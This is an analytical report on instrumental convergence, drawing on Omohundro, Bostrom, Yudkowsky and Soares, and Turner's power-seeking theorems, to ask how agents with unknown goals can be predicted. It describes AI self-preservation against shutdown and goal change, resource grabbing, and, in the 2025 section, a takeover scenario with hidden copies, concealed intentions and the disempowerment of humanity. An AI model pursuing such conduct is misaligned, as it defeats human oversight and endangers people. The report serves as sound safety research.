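# Instrumental convergence as a tool for predicting agents with unknown goals

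## What it means to predict an agent whose goals are unknown

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals give agents reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, one person might save money to travel and another to open a school. An observer who didn't know which of the two they were dealing with could still guess that the person would accept a raise.

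The claim attracts attention mainly because of artificial intelligence. Engineers may one day build an agent far more capable than any human without knowing what it ultimately wants. If instrumental convergence holds, they could still predict some of its behavior, such as trying to survive or gather resources. This report uses "agent" in roughly the same sense as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), to mean a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that does what its beliefs suggest will best serve those goals. Saying that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for its having such a goal and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

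### Utility and expected utility

Most of the formal work borrows its model of an agent from decision theory. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The agent usually chooses between lotteries rather than outcomes. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and an expected-utility maximizer chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

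The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it; without it, her hands are free but she gets wet if it rains. The entry gives two sets of utilities, which here belong to two walkers, Ann and Ben.

| | Rain (60%) | No rain (40%) | Expected utility |
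|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann leaves it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ben takes the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben leaves it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Ann's figure for leaving the umbrella is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she takes it. Ben's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so he leaves it at home. Yet Ann and Ben rank the three outcomes in the same order, agree about the weather and make no mistakes. A forecaster who knew this order, and knew that both were perfectly rational, still could not predict what either would do. Predicting an agent without knowing even the order is harder still.

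The model also doesn't specify what the agent values. Tarsney stresses that expected-utility maximization is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals and is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Because it is so general, the model on its own rules out almost nothing. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, if the function is allowed to be strange enough. To turn "it will maximize its expected utility" into a forecast, the forecaster has to add something about which utility functions are likely, or about what most of them have in common.

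### The thesis and its forerunner

Steve Omohundro made an early attempt to say what advanced AI systems have in common. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) asks the audience to imagine unplugging a machine whose only aim is to play chess. Unplugged, the robot can't play, which is about the worst outcome by its own values, so it will act to prevent this. Similar reasoning yields the other drives. The robot has reason to improve itself, for instance, because better search algorithms would improve its play. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have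 universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that the robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It would also want computing power and money (for chess books and tutors), and nothing in its utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. The robot would seek survival and wealth because they help it play chess, even though nobody gave it either as a goal.

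Most later writers quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the idea. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he states the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that attaining several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credits Omohundro as a pioneer but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He gives the example of filing tax returns, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies but not something people have a drive to do.

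Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, each with conditions: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Survival matters to an agent whose goal extends into the future, because the agent can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists. But software can copy itself, so a program may care little about the fate of any one copy. Bostrom thinks goal preservation is more fundamental than survival for such agents, because a copy with the same goals will carry on the work, but the original won't if its goals change. An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little use for more intelligence.

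Bostrom's sentence combines two claims that Gallow separates in *Instrumental Divergence*: that resources, technology and the rest would be valuable for the agent to have, and that it will be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether a pursuit makes sense depends on what the agent would lose by it, how likely it is to succeed and what else the agent could be doing. Predicting behaviour requires the second claim, which does not follow from the first alone. The difference between the claims could be large for an agent with many goals, but it seems small for the chess robot, which cares only about chess and so, as Omohundro describes it, has hardly anything to lose.

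### Three routes to a prediction

In the same paper, Bostrom defends a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent agent might care about human welfare, or it might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If that is right, nobody can work out what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. Bostrom argues that we can still predict some of what a superintelligence would do, and he offers three ways to do so.

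One way to predict such an agent is through its designers. If they can engineer a lasting goal into the agent, it will pursue that goal, and it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. This allows predictions before the agent exists, based on who will build it and what they will want. The method depends on the engineering, and Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. People still disagree about how hard it will be to give AI agents the goals their makers intend, and Tarsney calls it unclear.

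We might also be able to predict an agent that inherited its motives from a human. If engineers made a digital mind by copying a particular person's brain in fine detail, the copy might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after upgrades that made it superintelligent. The person's friends could then predict the copy much as they predicted the original. Bostrom advises caution, since the copying or the upgrades could corrupt the motives. The method also doesn't apply to agents that aren't modelled on a human.

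Forecasters can also use convergent instrumental reasons, which don't require that a designer succeeded in giving the agent its intended goals or that the agent was modeled on a human. Bostrom thinks some of these predictions may be possible "even if we know virtually nothing" about the agent's final goals. But the agent must be competent enough to recognize the reasons. A chess robot that can't see that it needs power to play future games will not guard its plug. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice such reasons, so on Bostrom's account the method becomes more useful as the agent becomes more capable.

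Predicting an agent's behavior from convergent instrumental reasons is a fallback for when its goals are unknown. Anyone who knows that an agent wants to cure malaria should start from that goal. But the situation that worries people most is one in which the designers tried to give an agent one goal, gave it a different one, and did not notice. They would then make confident but wrong predictions based on the goal they intended, and the agent is not a copy of a human whose goals they could consult instead. That leaves only convergent instrumental reasons, so it matters how much can be predicted from them.

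### Outcome, means and action

The outcome of a superintelligence's actions may be predictable even when the actions themselves are not. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses the example of a chess program that plays far better than its human opponent to answer the common objection that a superintelligence would be inherently unpredictable. The opponent can predict with great confidence that the program will win, but he cannot predict its next move. If he could, he would play as well as it does. Writers on AI call this predicament Vingean uncertainty.

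A prediction about an agent can concern the final outcome, a particular action or, between the two, the general kind of means the agent will use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition as large classes of strategies. A forecast that an agent will gather resources leaves open whether it will trade, mine or steal.

The chess example is easier than the problem it stands for, though, because the human can predict how the game will end from knowing that the program is trying to win. Suppose he did not know its goal. The program might be trying to win, to get itself checkmated as fast as possible, or to keep its queen on the board for as long as it can. He could no longer predict the result, and knowing that the program is skilled would not help, since a very strong player who wants to lose will manage it. He could still predict something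 about the means, because a program with any of these goals needs the game to continue and would gain nothing from being shut down on move ten.

When an agent's goals are unknown, the outcome is usually as hard to predict as its actions. One superintelligence might fill its computers with digits of pi, while another might make paperclips. Instrumental convergence mainly helps predict means. According to Bostrom, we can predict that the agent will pursue the convergent values, but "not the specific actions" by which it does so. It may devise plans that would never occur to a human, possibly using undiscovered physics.

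The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to gather resources by building infrastructure that spreads out from its home planet in a sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light. That is a forecast about means, but its scale is so large that it also determines much of the outcome, whatever the resources are for. The forecast "the robot will stop the engineer from reaching the plug" is close to predicting a particular action, so it depends on details such as whether the robot can move.

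### What makes such a forecast good

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. They are sharp if they concentrate on a narrow range of possibilities. Sharp forecasts are harder to keep calibrated than vague ones.

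Forecasts from instrumental convergence can be very vague. "It will seek resources" describes both an agent that rents one more server and one that dismantles the planet. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, illustrates this with money. Most people pursue it to some degree, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks control of the whole world. An argument that an agent will seek resources in a mild way does not show that it will do so in an extreme way. Any forecast should therefore be judged partly on how precisely it specifies what the agent will do and to what degree.

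A prediction should also be more accurate than a guess. Meteorologists call this "skill", which the verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, defines as accuracy relative to some reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as random chance. For an agent with unknown goals, Gallow's baseline is the chance that a forecaster with no information names the right option, which is 1/*n* if the agent has *n* options. Suppose an agent has five options and the forecaster can show that one of them has a 30% chance instead of 20%. She has learned something about the agent, although it will probably choose a different option. Gallow calls an option "convergent" in this weak sense when its probability exceeds 1/*n*, and he distinguishes this from its being more likely than not. The baseline is higher when a forecast covers several options. If four of the five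 options leave the agent running, a blind guess that it will stay running is right 80% of the time, so a theory has to do better than that to have skill.

There is no record of how often forecasts about superintelligent agents come true. Armstrong and colleagues observe that predictions about a machine nobody has built leave little room for the usual cycle of hypothesis and test. One can instead calculate what a random agent would do, meaning an imagined maximizer whose utility function is drawn at random, or look at people, firms and existing AI agents, but each of these substitutes has its own weaknesses.

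Finally, some possible observation has to count against the forecast. Armstrong and colleagues divide Omohundro's argument into a weak claim, that AI systems *could* develop his drives, and a strong claim, that they very likely *would*. They judge the weak claim nearly certain and the strong one dependent on further assumptions. But the weak claim is compatible with anything an AI system might do. The strong claim could be shown wrong, and they test it against human beings, many of whom turn down high-powered careers or make no effort to become more rational. A defender can reply that a superintelligence would differ from those people, or that the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Either reply might be true, but Armstrong and colleagues find no real evidence for them in Omohundro's paper.

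The wording of the thesis also makes failed predictions easy to explain away. If an agent lets an engineer shut it down, its training may have "explicitly counteracted" the drive to preserve itself. A single exception also doesn't refute a claim about "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals. These hedges are reasonable, since nobody believes that every agent will resist shutdown in every situation, but they mean a fair test has to specify the agents, the situation and the expected frequency in advance. If a thousand agents with assorted goals choose among the same five options, only one of which prevents their shutdown, and about two hundred pick that one, the forecast of self-preservation has failed in that situation, because random choice would produce the same result.

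## The case that means can be predicted when ends cannot

Steve Omohundro began his work on AI drives by asking, in the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), whether anyone could predict the behavior of systems that rewrite themselves, and whether such systems would still behave as intended after many generations of changes. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), a lecture from that September, he argues that self-improvement should make these systems easier to predict, because it pushes every design toward the same one. He concedes that they might at first seem extremely unpredictable, since someone who understands today's version may not understand the version it builds next.

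Everything an agent does uses up space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), and Omohundro argues that some patterns of preference waste these resources. Imagine someone who would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, rather in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and rather in Palo Alto than in Berkeley. He will drive in circles and never end up anywhere he likes better. Omohundro calls this a vulnerability. Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals actually run into. Omohundro remembers a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. A system that can inspect its own design would look for such weaknesses before they cause any harm. Building on work by John von Neumann and others, Omohundro argues that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer.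 He therefore expects textbook economics to describe AI systems much better than it describes people.

He tells his audience that they can predict such an agent by looking for the action that most increases its expected utility. More resources help with almost any goal, so he derives four drives: to use resources efficiently, to survive, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of producing utility, which he calls creativity. A machine built to play chess may try to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space.

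Bostrom doubts that agents have a general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding slightly incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Omohundro partly allows for this in his 2008 talk, where he says a system would remove its irrationalities if doing so didn't take too many resources. The disagreement probably matters little for the main forecasts, because a chess robot with muddled beliefs about horse racing can still see that it won't play chess while unplugged. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument for self-protection to one sentence about this robot.

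### What a weaker player can foresee

A forecaster has trouble applying Omohundro's recipe to an agent smarter than she is, because she can't work out its best action herself. This problem is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story.

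In *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes what a forecaster can know about an agent without being able to predict its next action. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and its opponent, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. These probabilities are calibrated, but not at all sharp. RandomBlue is an imaginary program that picks its moves at random using the opponent's probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

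Also, when Deep Blue makes a move its opponent thought unlikely, he should expect a worse result than he did before, because the program has presumably found something he missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

So knowing that an agent is competent can be very useful, even if it doesn't improve the forecast of any single action. Yudkowsky describes the same situation with human players in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, and would guess the same next move for either. If he believes Kasparov is the better player, that belief has to affect whom he expects to win.

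Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a newer program, Stockfish 17, as an example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the exact actions of smarter AIs are harder to predict, but that it is easier to predict that these AIs will achieve whatever they were aiming for. The exception is a domain so simple that people already know the best play, such as tic-tac-toe, which nobody can play in a surprising and superhuman way.

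### Adding the means to the forecast

These forecasts all depend on knowing that the machine is trying to win. Yudkowsky's *Instrumental convergence*, on Arbital, presents convergence as a caveat to Vingean uncertainty that applies even when the agent's goal is unknown. Someone who can't predict the agent's exact actions may still be able to predict that its intermediate steps will fall into certain broad categories.

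He compares the real world to an extremely complicated game in which a very skilled player must first choose between two moves, "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". No human could foresee how the player will continue, but with only two options, a human can make a good guess at the better one.

Yudkowsky generalizes this by dividing possible strategies into a class X and the rest. X is convergent if, for most goals that can be described briefly, the best strategy is in X. He tries this out on four goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, and filling the galaxies with happy beings. Even the agent with the button can use more resources. Pressing it takes hardly any, but however well the agent guards the button, one more fortress or energy store would make it slightly safer. Yudkowsky imagines the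 agent using up another star to raise the probability that the button stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999. An agent will have a use for every joule of energy if, for each plan it could follow, there is a better plan that uses one joule more.

Yudkowsky's definition concerns the *best* strategy, so X has to be better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. He writes that you could get to San Francisco by paying him $20,000 for a plane ticket, but you would do better to pay someone else $400. The definition therefore includes the stronger of the two claims that Gallow separates, the one about what it is rational to pursue. It also makes convergence harder to establish, because the forecaster has to consider what else the agent could do.

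As in Bostrom's example of tax returns, an agent doesn't need a separate urge to pursue an instrumental goal. It has to work out in each situation whether doing so is the best strategy. A paperclip maximizer wants steel in general, but it would not tear down a working paperclip factory to get it. Bostrom therefore warns that an AI that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that yields the most digits, and turn on them when it no longer does.

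### The alien cables

Yudkowsky also gives an example of inferring an agent from the means it uses. Travelers land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. They have no idea what it is for, but they would still conclude that somebody built it. Hard metal pipes keep their shape, which suits a builder who has found the best size and route for moving something. Superconductors look like an efficient way to move energy. Builders with all kinds of goals need to move materials and energy, and rocks don't form such structures on their own.

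The travelers' reasoning is Bayesian. They compare how likely the cables would be if someone had built the structure with how likely they would be if nobody had. Invented numbers show how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that before landing the travelers thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the planet had builders. Suppose also that builders would have a one in ten chance of putting up superconducting cables, and geology a one in a billion chance of producing them. After seeing the cables, the travelers should put the odds in favor of builders at about 100,000 to 1.

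With these numbers, though, most builders would not use superconducting cables. The inference works because geology would almost never produce them. If the travelers had known from the start only that the planet had builders, they would have put the chance of finding the cables at just 10%. So people can recognize something as designed without knowing its purpose, even if they could not have predicted the design. Yudkowsky claims that the best way to move energy is probably much the same for an agent making diamonds as for one making paperclips, but he doesn't claim to know that superconductors are the best way. His claim supports predicting that both agents will move energy efficiently and that their equipment will look similar, but not what that equipment will look like.

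In an earlier version of the example, *Recognizing Intelligence* from November 2008, the travelers find superconducting wires and hundreds of tightly matched gears. One reader objected in a comment that people would only be noticing that the object doesn't look like anything natural on Earth. A pile of garbage looks unnatural too, and aliens who took it for a machine with an unknown purpose would be mistaken. The reader is right that the inference needs background knowledge, which in the calculation is the one-in-a-billion figure for geology. But the aliens would be right that someone had made the garbage, and mistaken in assuming that all of it served a goal.

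### Working out a probability

To make a forecast, one has to go in the other direction, from possible goals to a strategy. Suppose a forecaster considers a long list of goals that an AI might have. Goals with a combined probability of 80% would each make the agent 90% likely to adopt strategy X, such as gathering more computing power. Under the rest of the goals, X is only 10% likely. The overall probability of X is the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each group of goals:

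0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

She can be 74% confident that the agent will adopt X without knowing which of the goals it has, well above the 50% she would get from a coin toss between X and not-X. But that figure depends entirely on the numbers she puts in, as a few variations show.

| Probability of goals that favor X | Chance of X under those goals | Chance of X under the other goals | Overall probability of X |
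|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The left-hand column holds the weights, which are the probabilities the forecaster assigns to each group of goals. Yudkowsky sketches one way to set them. He starts with every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, and keeps those that could serve as utility functions and that a realistic computer could use to search for good plans. X counts as convergent if it intuitively seems that at least 90% of the remaining programs would favor it. He calls the 90% threshold arbitrary.

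The count can only be a thought experiment, because there are far more such programs than atoms in the observable universe. Counting each program equally also favors long ones. There are twice as many strings of 1,000 bits as of 999, so before any filtering, nearly all the weight falls on the longest programs. A forecaster who expects AI systems to have simple goals would weight the programs differently and might get a different answer. Later writers have proved theorems about randomly drawn utility functions, which replace some of the intuition but still require an assumption about how the functions are drawn.

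Even an exact count would describe only possible agents, and people will not build AI by picking from them at random. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that a claim of convergence is not by itself a prediction about the future, because developers might deliberately build agents that don't gather resources. Suppose that 80% of possible goals favor X, but the forecaster gives developers an even chance of building an agent whose goal does not. If a failed attempt produces an agent with a typical goal, the probability that the agent's goal favors X falls to 40%. The overall probability of X is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so she should bet against X.

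The 90% and 10% figures link goals to strategies and are just as hard to estimate. They depend on whether the agent will notice that X would help, can do X, and has a better option. Some critics argue that nobody can estimate them without knowing how the AI was trained.

### Why competence should help

Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky all expect goals and strategies to be more closely linked as agents become more capable. One argument for this, from Bostrom, is that smarter agents are better at noticing instrumental reasons. Yudkowsky adds that, given a chess problem humans can solve, two very strong programs are more likely to solve it the same way than two weak ones, whose individual quirks may lead them to odd solutions.

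The comparison supports only part of the claim, because both programs have the same goal. It suggests that a more competent agent's behavior depends more on its goal and situation and less on its quirks and mistakes. Suppose that the figures in the calculation were 90% and 10%, rather than 100% and 0%, only because of mistakes. A perfectly competent agent would then adopt X with a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.74. The probability could not rise further, because 20% of the weight is on goals that favor something else. If only 20% of the weight were on goals that favor X, competence would lower the probability from 0.26 to 0.20. Competence therefore helps a forecaster only if she is right about what most of the possible goals favor.

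Bostrom has another argument, which may be better because it concerns the weights themselves. Whether a goal favors gathering resources depends partly on how hard they are to gather. An agent with poor technology may find them not worth the effort. But a superintelligence that could build a self-replicating space probe would need only one to succeed to start colonizing much of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the agent cared only about its home planet, because it could use the extra matter for defenses, or for computers to work out better ways of using the planet. Better technology would thus move many goals into the group that favors X.

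Bostrom even applies this to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, with less benefit each time, provided, he says, that it has nothing better to do. A slight preference for leaving the stars alone might be enough to stop the checking, so the example works best for an agent with a single goal and nearly free resources.

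Yudkowsky writes that an agent won't automatically see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more resources. A simpler system could come to treat computing power similarly without understanding this, if programmers gave it more, it did better as a result, and its training reinforced whatever had led to that. He thought the machine learning of 2016 was below the level at which the phenomenon should become visible.

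### The argument in 2025

In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the argument to general readers. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all need to stop for fuel sometimes. Likewise, a superintelligence's instrumental goals are "a bit more predictable" than its final goals, and allow "some relatively easy calls" about what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to try to survive, to improve its technology as far as physics allows, and to claim the stars as resources. They think it would want as few rival superintelligences as possible, preferably none, because it would have to share the universe with them. They also expect it to prefer plans that are fast and reliable and leave few decisions to anyone else.

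They then imagine what they would do in the AI's position. In their scenario, the AI avoids anything that might make people suspicious until it has copies of itself running where nobody will look, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It hires people for small jobs that seem innocent on their own, and uses them to build up factories under its control. Eventually it takes away humanity's ability to interfere with it or to create a competing AI.

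Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find strategies "at least as useful as this", but they don't predict that it would follow this particular plan. Yudkowsky had argued similarly on Arbital. If a paperclip maximizer with no opposition could get 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips by spreading out and converting all the matter it reached into paperclips, we should expect it to get at least that many, whatever it actually does. This gets around Vingean uncertainty because a human needs to find only one good plan to set a minimum. But the minimum is for how well the agent achieves its goal, and an even better plan might use quite different means. Allowing for better plans therefore makes the forecast less vulnerable to surprises but also less informative.

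The forecast also depends on assumptions about the AI's preferences, not just its competence. The superintelligence in the supplement has somewhere between a hundred and ten million strange preferences, and happy, free humans aren't the best way to satisfy any of them. Some of these preferences are open-ended, so the AI can always use more resources to satisfy them further. Such an agent would have reason to expand, and humans would be in the way. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an AI could instead care deeply about people, which is why they stress the "almost" when they write that these strategies are useful for almost any goal. Their confidence therefore depends on a separate claim, that developers using current methods can't reliably choose what a superintelligence will want.

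The forecast is also hard to check, because the imagined AI would hide its intentions. Until it was safe from interference, it would avoid doing anything it thought people could detect and respond to. A dangerous AI would therefore look much like a friendly one for a while, and good behavior during that time would be weak evidence against the forecast.

### Exceptions and unforeseen means

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its own final goals on purpose. It might do so to win the trust of others who can inspect its goals, for example by adopting a final goal of keeping its promises. It might want to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about its goals. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming a compassionate agent. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and rarely matters.

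Omohundro describes similar exceptions. In his 2008 talk he credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* he adds that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. He calls situations in which a system would want to change its utility function rare and artificial. But they might be common in a world where many AI agents can read one another's goals and need to make deals.

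The other instrumental goals have exceptions too. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs much. A world government might avoid a useful technology because it would also help rebels. Resources may not be worth pursuing for an agent that arrives after others have taken them. Bostrom admits that we don't fully understand how the presence of other superintelligences would change the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more confidently that if several superintelligences agreed to divide the resources within reach, the group would have the same reason as a single one to keep newcomers out.

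Bostrom warns that a superintelligence may find means that haven't occurred to us, which weakens specific forecasts more than general ones. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to find that acquiring no resources works better than acquiring some. It is much more likely to find a better way to get them than mining with pickaxes. Even if superintelligences converge on the same means, humans may fail to predict what those means are. Two with different goals might both discover the same unknown physics and use it to build nearly identical machines that no human would have predicted.

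## The case from theorems about randomly drawn goals

Yudkowsky judged by intuition what most goals would favor. Other researchers have proved theorems about this by working out which options an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to choose.

A robot stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a room where the robot must choose painting, gardening or chess and then do it forever. The robot is patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. A forecaster who knows nothing about its goals draws a utility for each of the four final states, independently and from the same distribution. Each state then has a 1/4 chance of being the robot's favorite. The robot can reach three of the four only through the room, so it will enter the room with probability 3/4.

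Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the four states have utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest utility in six of the 24 possible orders. In each of those six, swapping shutdown's utility with that of painting, gardening or chess makes that activity the best state. These swaps produce the other 18 orders, all of which favor the room. The argument requires only that there are no ties and that the symmetry assumption holds, meaning that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves a utility function equally probable. The draws need not be independent. Ties can lower the probability that the robot enters the room. If three of the four states always shared the top utility, and the robot tossed a coin whenever the two doors were equally good, that probability would be 5/8.

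Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this count. Suppose that *n* different swaps each turn any utility function favoring a smaller set of outcomes into one favoring a larger set, and that no two of the results coincide. Then at least *n* times as many arrangements of the utilities favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. In their simplified game of Pac-Man, the player either dies to a ghost at once or escapes and reaches a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings, four favor escape. The imbalance grows with the number of alternatives. If the robot's room led to 99 final states instead of three, the robot would enter it with probability 99%.

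The count doesn't depend on the agent having good reasons for its choice. Turner and Tadepalli point out that an agent that picked its final outcome at random would also usually escape the ghost. Similarly, a robot that picked one of the four final states at random and went there would enter the room three times in four, as often as the maximizer. But a robot that chose between the two doors by tossing a coin would enter the room only half the time, which is the baseline for a guess between two doors. The forecast beats that baseline because it assumes that the robot chooses a door based on the final states behind it.

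The case also assumes that the agent is patient. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal blog post about some of the theorems, describes a game in which the player can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. A player who cares only about the next moment compares the candy with the experience of waiting, and is equally likely to prefer either. A patient player compares all three endings, two of which require waiting, and so waits with probability 2/3.

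### What is optimal for most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by rewarding them. The agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward from each state it visits. In each state it chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward's value is multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the greatest discounted total. The reward function replaces the utility function, except that the agent collects rewards along the way and not only at the end.

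Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average if someone drew its reward function at random:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the greatest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. Shutdown, for example, gives the same reward *R* forever, for a total of *R*/(1 − γ). Subtracting *R* leaves γ*R*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor leaves *R*. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average *R* is 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. For a patient agent, a choice between two permanent states has a POWER of 2/3, and a choice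 among three has 3/4.

That last figure equals the probability that the robot enters the room because the utilities are drawn uniformly. The chance that shutdown's utility falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number, so the chance that it falls below the utility of the best state in the room is the average utility of that best state.

An early version of the theorems, which the post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* summarizes, required independent, identically distributed rewards. Turner and colleagues later replaced this requirement with a method that starts with any reward function and counts the versions of it produced by rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose that one of the robot's four final states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. Of the four versions, three favor the room and one favors shutdown. If two states have a reward of 1, there are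 six versions, of which three favor the room and three are ties. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favor an option, they mean that, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of its versions favor that option as favor the alternative.

The forecaster doesn't have to choose a probability distribution to use the vote, but to get a probability from it, she has to treat the versions as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, and they add that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

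They prove that an option wins or ties the vote if the future it leads to contains a relabeled copy of the future the other option leads to. In that case, moving toward the larger future is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate, provided the agent has no other way into either future. However, the copy has to match step by step, a condition that is hard to meet. Even the corridor example doesn't meet it, because the robot reaches shutdown in one step and painting in two.

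Another theorem does cover the corridor. It concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the states they keep visiting matter. Such agents tend to end up in the larger set of lasting possibilities, and tend to avoid any one permanent state if there are several others. These models usually represent shutdown as a single permanent state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other lasting states. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

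However, the theorem applies to painting just as it does to shutdown. Painting is also one state out of four, and the robot ends up painting only a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues similarly note that a robot in a room will tend not to stay at the exact center forever, though it may well pass through it.

The theorems also don't imply that agents always go where they would have more power. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues construct, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to a state with a POWER of 2/3. But going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for most reward functions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates this with travel. Someone who has to reach a random point on Earth will probably drive to the nearest airport first, unless they own a jet that can take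 them anywhere from home. Agents also give up power when they use it, as people do when they spend money they have earned.

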